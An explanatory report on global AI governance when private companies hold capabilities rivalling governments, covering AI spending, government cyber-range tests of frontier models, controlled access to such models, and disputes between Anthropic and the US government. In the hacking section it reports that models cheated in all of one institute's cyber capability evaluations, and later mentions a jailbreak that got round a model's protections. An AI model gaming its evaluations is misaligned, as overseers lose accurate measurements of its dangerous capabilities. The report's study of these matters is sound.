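# Global governance when private actors hold AI capabilities that rival those of governments

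## What is global governance, and who counts as a non-state actor?

Global governance means managing problems that cross borders without a world government. States have done most of this by making treaties with one another. That arrangement suits artificial intelligence (AI) badly, because companies do not make treaties, and a few private companies make most of the decisions about which of the most powerful AI systems to build, how to test them and who can use them. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement on Government.nl, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It is harder to settle who should write the rules and how those rules could bind the companies.

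### States, treaties and regimes

"Governance" is a broader term than "government". In *Global governance*, Koenig-Archibugi (2019) uses it for setting up and running rules that help people cooperate, whereas a government is an organisation that administers and enforces such rules. Governance can therefore exist without a government, as in the world's handling of ozone depletion. In *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995), the Commission on Global Governance, an international panel of public figures, used the word for "the many ways individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs". One of its examples was a stock exchange that regulates itself under government oversight. The panel already counted multinational corporations among the participants in global governance, though it regarded states as the primary public institutions.

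At least on paper, a state has sovereignty and a company does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core definition as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to give orders and have them obeyed, which is more than the power to force compliance. Supreme means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher. The government of Pennsylvania is not supreme, for example, because the United States Constitution outranks it. Police chiefs and corporate executives also give orders, but always under somebody else's law. Sovereignty also requires other states to keep out, and the Charter of the United Nations sharply restricts intervention. If a model built in California causes harm in Kenya, Kenyan officials can regulate what the company sells in Kenya, but they have to go through the US government to inspect the servers in its California offices.

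A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments promised to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. International organisations, which are bodies such as the United Nations that states set up and belong to, can also make treaties, and states drew up the *Vienna Convention* (1986) to cover these. Its definition of a treaty includes agreements made by states and international organisations, but not by companies. An agreement between a government and a company may be a contract or a political declaration, but it is not a treaty in this sense.

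A treaty normally applies to a company through a state, which joins the treaty, passes a law that puts it into effect at home, and enforces that law. For example, DuPont, a leading maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, was never a party to the Montreal Protocol, but the United States was. Congress wrote the phase-out of these chemicals into the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforced it against DuPont and everyone else who made or imported them.

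The chain can fail at any step. A state can stay out of the treaty, pass a weak law, or lack officials who can tell whether a company is complying. The last is a real worry with AI. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, claimed in *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) that only the developers understand most of what they are creating and most of what it can do. If so, a government would have to rely on the companies to find out whether they were obeying its law.

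A treaty is usually one part of a regime, the term scholars of international relations use for the principles, rules and procedures around which expectations converge in one area. The nuclear regime, for example, includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and its inspections, and the export guidelines that supplier countries have agreed on. States built that regime, and in this report "regime" on its own means one built by states. But businesses also build regimes. Koenig-Archibugi cites a large study of global business regulation by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who found that state regulation followed industry practice more often than the reverse.

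Many of the regimes that people cite as models for AI deal with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Bremmer and Suleyman consider nearly all AI dual-use. Their example is a program built to diagnose diseases that might also be able to devise a new one. It is easy to write a ban on the harmful use, but banning the technology itself would also prevent the diagnoses, so regimes for dual-use technology tend to rely heavily on licences, thresholds and inspections.

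### Frontier AI, compute and open-weight models

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training rather than by hand. During training, the program processes large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its output. OpenAI's first large language model, GPT-1, had 117 million parameters in 2018. In 2023, outsiders believed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion.

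Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there. Frontier developers are the organisations that train such models. Almost all of them today are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Bremmer and Suleyman estimated in 2023 that the most advanced models used five billion times the computing power of the leading models of a decade earlier. Compute matters for governance because, unlike the rest of AI, it is physical, so a government can at least try to count it or stop it at a border. It sits in data centres, uses electricity and depends on chips that few firms can make.

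Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, far more than running it afterward. In 2023, a mid-range model could run on a machine that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Controlling chips may therefore slow the development of new models but do little about copies of existing ones.

Whether copies of a model circulate depends largely on what the developer does with the weights. Most frontier developers keep them on their own servers and process users' requests there, so they can monitor traffic, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately and alter it, including by removing the developer's built-in limits. Many writers call such models "open source", although strictly that would require publishing more than the weights. Publication cannot be undone.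 Weights can also become public without the developer's consent, as when Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023.

Smaller models also catch up with older large ones. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Many people may therefore be able to do what only a rich company could do a few years earlier.

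### Three kinds of non-state actor

A non-state actor is any person or group that acts internationally but is not a state or an organisation of states. Amnesty International, Shell and drug cartels all qualify, so the label alone is not very informative. For AI, it matters more whether a government can find the actor and has some power over it. Frontier developers, their suppliers and the users of open models differ greatly in this respect.

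Frontier developers owe their legal existence as companies to the states that registered them, and they are easy to find because they have offices, bank accounts and employees. Bremmer conceded in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that although cyberspace may be virtual, technology companies' servers, money and people are on the territory of states and subject to their laws. A state can license, fine or search a frontier developer on its soil, but most countries have none. Bremmer and Suleyman expected those countries' access to frontier AI to depend on their relations with a handful of rich corporations and states.

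Nobody trains a frontier model without the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, though these suppliers do not decide what the model may do. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and firms such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power from their data centres. Because chips are physical goods, governments can already control their sale, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China.

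Suppliers also have leverage. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia, which promotes "sovereign AI", a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Nvidia regards its own chips as integral to this, so a government that pursues sovereign AI by buying them arguably becomes dependent on Nvidia instead.

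The users of open-weight models are dispersed, and no register of them exists. Most are presumably students, researchers, hobbyists and small firms who just want a cheap, private tool. But criminals and terrorists can download the same files, and a government may learn about them only after they have caused harm. According to Srivastava and Bullock, Mexican drug cartels have used malware against journalists, and Hezbollah and Boko Haram have carried out cyber strikes against states. These cases are evidence that such groups are willing to use digital weapons, but not that any of them has used frontier AI.

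One firm can belong to more than one of these groups. Google, for example, trains frontier models, designs chips and rents out computing power. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor its government can control the people who use them.

### Where the technopolar idea comes from

The suspicion that private actors are taking over from states is older than AI. Susan Strange, a political economist at the University of Warwick, argued this in *The Retreat of the State* (Strange, 1996). She opens her first chapter, *The declining authority of states*, by suggesting that heads of government may be the last to recognise how much authority they have lost. The Susan Strange Archive's *The Erosion of the State* lists her three main reasons: war-making had become less important, governments could no longer control the value of their currencies, and people had stopped trusting them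 to provide welfare. The new authorities she describes range from mafias to the six big accounting firms.

Two of Strange's qualifications bear on AI. She thought some states had lost more power than others, and in the Susan Strange Archive's summary of *The Retreat of the State*, the United States is the prime example of one that kept significant power. She also thought some authority had passed to no one, leaving certain jobs of government undone. An open-weight model that circulates with nobody in charge fits that description fairly well.

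Bremmer supplied the word "technopolar" in 2021, in an article for *Foreign Affairs* called "The Technopolar Moment". He meant it as a successor to unipolar, bipolar and multipolar, and explained in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021) that big technology companies were increasingly geopolitical actors themselves. His main exhibit was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. They did this of their own accord, while Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's telling, were powerless to respond. Powerful companies were nothing new, he granted, but the older ones had worked in physical space and through governments, whereas technology companies had created the space in which they ruled. (The East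 India Company, which had an army of its own, is an awkward case for that contrast.)

Bremmer credited these companies with "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. A columnist quoted the phrase in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* and answered "Not really". The columnist is right under the strict definition of sovereignty. Facebook had a great deal of power, since it could silence a president on its own platform, but it had no supreme authority over any territory and remained subject to the law of the places where it operated. Bremmer's claim is easier to defend as a claim about capability, since companies can now do, or refuse to do, things that used to be up to governments.

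Bremmer and Suleyman applied the idea to AI in 2023. In their technopolar order, technology companies hold the kind of power in their domains that was once reserved for states. They wrote that, outside China, a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do, who could have access to them, and how and where people could use them. They made an exception for China because it had integrated its technology companies into the state, although Bremmer had named Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alongside the American firms two years earlier. They did not claim to know whether the few leading companies would keep their advantage or lose it to many smaller ones as open models spread. In either case, they thought the AI revolution would happen outside government, so companies should sign international agreements alongside states, an arrangement that would include the company Suleyman was running.

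Others doubt that power is simply moving from states to companies. Koenig-Archibugi's 2019 review of the evidence found that the balance in global policy-making still favoured states, but it predates the current generation of AI. Srivastava and Bullock expect entanglement, in which governments and companies cooperate and fight over the same systems and neither replaces the other. Bremmer, who earlier focused on the contest between governments and companies, warns in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* of the danger that the two will fuse.

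The case for a new kind of global governance depends on how three questions come out:

- Is the premise true? Private AI capability might exceed what governments have and still be theirs to command, so it takes evidence both on who has the better systems and on who wins when the two sides clash.
- Do the precedents fit? Bremmer and Suleyman thought the comparison with nuclear arms control was going out of date, because AI is far easier to copy and steal than a bomb and because companies control it. Chemicals and biology, where private industry has long been involved, may be closer.
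- What could extend or replace the usual route from treaty to national law to company? An answer that works for a developer with a head office may do nothing about a stranger with a downloaded model.

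## How do AI companies compare with governments?

The largest technology companies spend far more on AI than the US government is publicly known to spend. In 2026, one frontier developer had a hacking tool that several European governments wanted but could not get. It is harder to establish whether the companies' systems can do more than governments' own, because governments keep their best capabilities secret.

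### Money

Comparisons between AI companies and governments often set private investment against public research spending. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts private investment in US AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and US government spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The ratio is about 33 to 1, but the two figures measure different things. Private investment may fund research, but it may also fund marketing or data centres, or go unspent for a year. The figures also cover different years, and the government figure excludes defence.

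Estimates of US government AI spending that leave out defence miss much of it. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal AI spending is rising sharply and is concentrated in the Defense Department. Dubach's blog post *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. The $13.4 billion is a request, not actual spending, and nobody outside government can give an exact total. The US think tank SCSP (2024) tried to add up five years of federal AI research funding and found no standard or timely reporting to work from.

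A company's own research budget makes a fairer comparison. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development at around $19 billion in 2025, out of total spending of $34 billion. OpenAI therefore spent nearly six times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research, and more than the Pentagon's request. But it also built on decades of federally funded research, which a comparison of recent budgets leaves out. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* points out that this research laid the foundations of modern AI.

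Capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is larger still. In February, *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) put the 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at around $700 billion, based partly on analysts' estimates. The whole US defence request for fiscal 2026 was $892.6 billion, according to Dubach, and no other country publishes a military budget close to $700 billion. The companies' plans are good evidence of how much money they can raise, but poor evidence of military strength, because they build most data centres to serve paying customers.

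In February 2026, OpenAI researchers made the narrower claim that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of "nearly every country in the world" (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*, quoted by Segal). They call their estimate rough, because companies do not usually separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running commercial products. They cite private US investment of over $100 billion in 2024 and private infrastructure spending of several times that in 2025, compared with about $140 billion for the US Defense Department's research, development, testing and evaluation in 2025.

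The claim is probably true, mainly because most countries spend so little on military research. According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States spent $78.1 billion on military research in 2016, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, combined. The others together spent about $11 billion, which OpenAI's research budget alone would now exceed. China is harder to compare because it is outside the OECD and the paper gives no figure for its military research. Defense One (2026) reports that the Chinese government says it allocated $569 billion to research and engineering last year, but that covers far more than weapons or AI.

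Segal uses the quotation to illustrate the private sector's overwhelming influence. Pruet and colleagues concluded from the same quotation that governments would gain access to faster scientific progress, paid for by somebody else. OpenAI has an interest in governments seeing it that way. But Pruet and colleagues have a point, since a government can buy what the companies make, and the companies' spending may then add to the government's power.

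Regulators are much further behind AI companies than militaries are. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while the UK committed £100 million over two years to what is now its AI Security Institute (AISI). At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spent £100 million in less than two days. A regulator needs enough money to run its own tests, but it does not need to outspend the companies it regulates.

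### Compute and expertise

Money matters here mostly because it buys chips. Most AI models are trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million of them dedicated to AI. Companies presumably own most of these, but the available figures are not broken down by owner. Segal reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 percent. Each country's share includes both company data centres and government supercomputers, so these percentages do not show whether companies have more compute than governments.

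Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time a government would need to turn computing capacity to a national purpose. This would be more informative than a count of chips, because a government that could take over a data centre within a week is in a very different position from one that would need two years or has no large data centre on its territory.

US agencies may be short of chips. In a letter arguing that the government should have "strategic compute" in place before it needs it, OpenAI cites a May 2026 *New York Times* report on a shortage at the spy agencies. OpenAI would benefit from such a policy, so its letter is weak evidence. The letter also describes a case in which the government had the hardware but used a company's model. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran OpenAI's o3 on a government supercomputer there.

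According to Chatham House, regulators largely lack the compute to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Most cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry. They also cannot compel full disclosure of training data, model designs or safety tests, which makes it hard to write sensible rules. OpenAI, for example, declined to publish the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4 (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*).

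But knowing how to build a model is only part of the relevant expertise. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often thought the decisive factor would be whether militaries and other institutions could absorb AI into their work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared failing to do so to sitting down to a feast with your jaw wired shut. A government that cannot use a good model gains little from having one. But AI companies also lack expertise that governments have, such as how to run a military campaign.

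Some public bodies have built real technical skill on small budgets. AISI is the best example, and its tests provide some of the strongest public evidence on what frontier models can do.

### Hacking ability

AISI's main test of hacking ability is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The test requires a model to sustain a long attack, while simpler tests check one skill at a time.

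Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems.

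AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck alone could explain the difference between three and six, but it is much harder to attribute to luck the fact that models can now finish the course at all.

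The more serious limitation is that the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely heavily on exact completion rates. However, AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and it expects that models would do better with a higher limit.

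Much of the public evidence about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, comes from OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems that are hardened (deliberately made difficult to break into) and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

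OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that it did. In expert-led assessments, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI released Astra two days later, after limiting its most advanced cyber functions to selected testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

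*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives a more restrained account. In tests that Irregular ran with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with a rating that depends on hardened systems, though the two companies may define "hardened" differently and they ran different tests. In any case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided to release the model.

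None of these tests compares a model with a government. AISI compares models with one another and with the time human experts need. Judging whether Astra rivals the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the US government's hacking, would require knowing what the NSA can do. The NSA does not publish that, and outsiders' guesses could be badly wrong. For example, Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before anyone described it in the open literature.

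The NSA could let its own staff attempt The Last Ones under AISI's conditions, but it would have little reason to publish the score. Even a published score would leave out much of what an intelligence agency brings to an operation, such as informants, intercepted messages and network access it may have gained years earlier. Agencies can also use the companies' models. It therefore remains unproven whether AI companies rival governments at hacking.

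### Who could use Mythos Preview?

It is much easier to document who controlled access. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software through Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. It explained that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

Anthropic named 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are based in the United States and none is a government. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the partners had found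 more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

Governments did not get equal treatment:

- **United States:** Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and senior officials before the announcement, and the NSA got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. This happened while Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon.
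- **United Kingdom:** AISI got enough access to run the tests described above. Gizmodo quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government had acted on the findings.
- **Germany:** The national cybersecurity agency, the BSI, got conversations about how the model worked but no chance to test it. It was the only one of eight European agencies contacted by Politico to confirm that it was in talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reports.
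- **European Union:** Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, according to The Next Web. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems on which European banks and governments relied.

The EU's demand took weeks to produce a result. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI meanwhile offered the European Commission access to its new model. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing.

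It is less clear when ENISA could use the model, or who was delaying its access. LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* says that the agency had no working access in early June and that new US controls restricted foreign access later that month. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* claims that the White House controlled access outside the United States and told the Commission to ask the White House for permission. Both are minor outlets, so their accounts need confirmation. Anthropic mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the US government before the June expansion, but the government's role could have been anything from giving advice to holding a veto.

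This affects how much we can conclude from Glasswing. A commentator in UN Today objected that a private company had decided who got access, with no government mandate or international oversight. That fits what is known of the April launch, but by June the US government may have been making some of those decisions. Who decided may have mattered little to the German government, because its cybersecurity agency could not use the model to look for holes in software, while JPMorganChase could.

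Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute over tax or regulation. Glasswing, though not retaliation, showed that a developer can make a government wait for access to a model it keeps on its own servers.

### What companies lack

An AI company that withholds a tool is still far from governing a country. Singh and Reuel cite Max Weber's definition of state power as a monopoly over the legitimate use of force. AI companies have security guards, but unlike the East India Company, none has an army or collects taxes.

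AI companies also don't rule any territory, and their data centres often draw electricity from a state-owned grid. Singh and Reuel point out that a government could cut off a company's power, or threaten to, and they cite a forecast that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030. As companies need more electricity, they have more reason to stay on good terms with whoever approves new power stations.

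Companies have no courts of their own either. They can write terms of service and close accounts, but they need a state's judges to enforce a contract or protect their property. When Anthropic wanted relief from the Pentagon, it had to ask a federal court.

Their money is also less secure than a government's. A company has to earn money from customers or raise it from investors, and either group can stop providing it. Alphabet is financing its spending partly with a hundred-year bond, according to Buntz. A government can tax everyone under its jurisdiction, including AI companies.

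Finally, companies have no public mandate. Anthropic may have chosen its Glasswing partners sensibly, but a German who disagreed with the choice could not vote out the company's management. Some governments have no elected mandate either, but those that do can at least claim to decide on behalf of the people who bear the risk.

AI companies are therefore unlikely to replace states. Susana Coroado, a scholar cited by Singh and Reuel, reaches the same conclusion about big technology companies in general but warns that their wealth may let them capture governments or sometimes ignore them. Capture is a more realistic danger than replacement, because a company that cannot make law can still try to influence those who do. Chatham House cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

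## Who prevails when a government and an AI company disagree?

So far, a government with jurisdiction over a company has usually been able to make it comply or penalize it for refusing. Other governments have mostly had to ask for the company's cooperation. The best recent evidence comes from two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026, which ended very differently. Starlink's role in Ukraine and Beijing's treatment of Chinese technology companies are also useful comparisons, although neither began as a dispute about AI.

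### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

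In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

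Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

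Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in two courts and got opposite results.

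On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case also requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into the models it supplied. Anthropic had a contract but no technical means of enforcing its terms, and it could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

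On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this case depended on a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build further refusals into Claude. The lack of a back door does not fully address that fear, because Anthropic still trains the next version.

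The Pentagon's best argument is reliability. In August Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish the supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

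The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Washington ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, and contractors are still unsure what it covers. For example, the National Law Review asks whether it applies to an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract.

The litigation continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the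 full court to grant one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. By its own estimate, Anthropic also lost billions of dollars in other business. The punishment has not ruined the company. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

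Any supplier can refuse to sell, so refusing does not make a company sovereign. A refusal matters more when the buyer has no alternative. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised these concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The refusal would have mattered far more if Anthropic had been the only company with a usable model. Anthropic came closer to that position in April with Mythos Preview.

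### The order that switched off Fable 5

Anthropic had much less room to refuse on 12 June, when it received an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had protections against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those protections and went to a limited group. The article calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

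Under the "deemed exports" rule in US export controls, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals whether they were inside the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It presumably could not sort its customers by nationality that evening, and a company whose software passes requests to Claude may not know its users' nationalities.

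The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's protections. The company described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, and the government did not publish evidence that could be used to check the company's account of the jailbreak.

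Anthropic complied with the export controls first and argued afterwards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government let the company partially redeploy Mythos 5 a few days before lifting the controls. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says this ended an 18-day standoff. Access began to return on 1 July.

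The government got security commitments in exchange. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to them. Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). He seems to have meant something closer to loyalty than the usual sense in AI safety, which is getting a model to do what its developers or users intend. The Commerce Department could presumably still issue a similar order about another model.

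The loss was limited for most users abroad because Anthropic's older models still worked. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their products were affected more, especially if their software automatically adopted the newest model. They had no notice and nobody obvious to appeal to, and their own governments could do little to help. Washington and Anthropic settled the matter between themselves, and a German minister who wanted Fable 5 back for German companies had no formal part in the talks.

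The order also made no exception for allied officials. Britain's AI Security Institute had spent the previous weeks helping to test Fable 5's protections. The order as written covered its British staff because they are foreign nationals under US law, though the two governments may have made other arrangements privately.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the clearest earlier case of a private company controlling a service essential to an army. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink service, and Musk activated it within hours. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery.

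In September 2022 Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. (Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally claimed that he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson corrected this.) In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kherson. That would be more serious than declining to extend the service, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

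Ukraine had no legal way to make an American company extend its coverage. It could complain, offer money or ask Washington to intervene. Musk had the final say on that operation, even though Ukraine's government was fighting for its survival.

Musk may not have been able to overrule the US government. In September 2023 he said that US sanctions had prevented SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without official approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. He said this a year after the event, and his claim that he would have obeyed was never tested because, by his account, no such order came. But the claim is plausible, because SpaceX depends on the US government for launch licences and much of its revenue.

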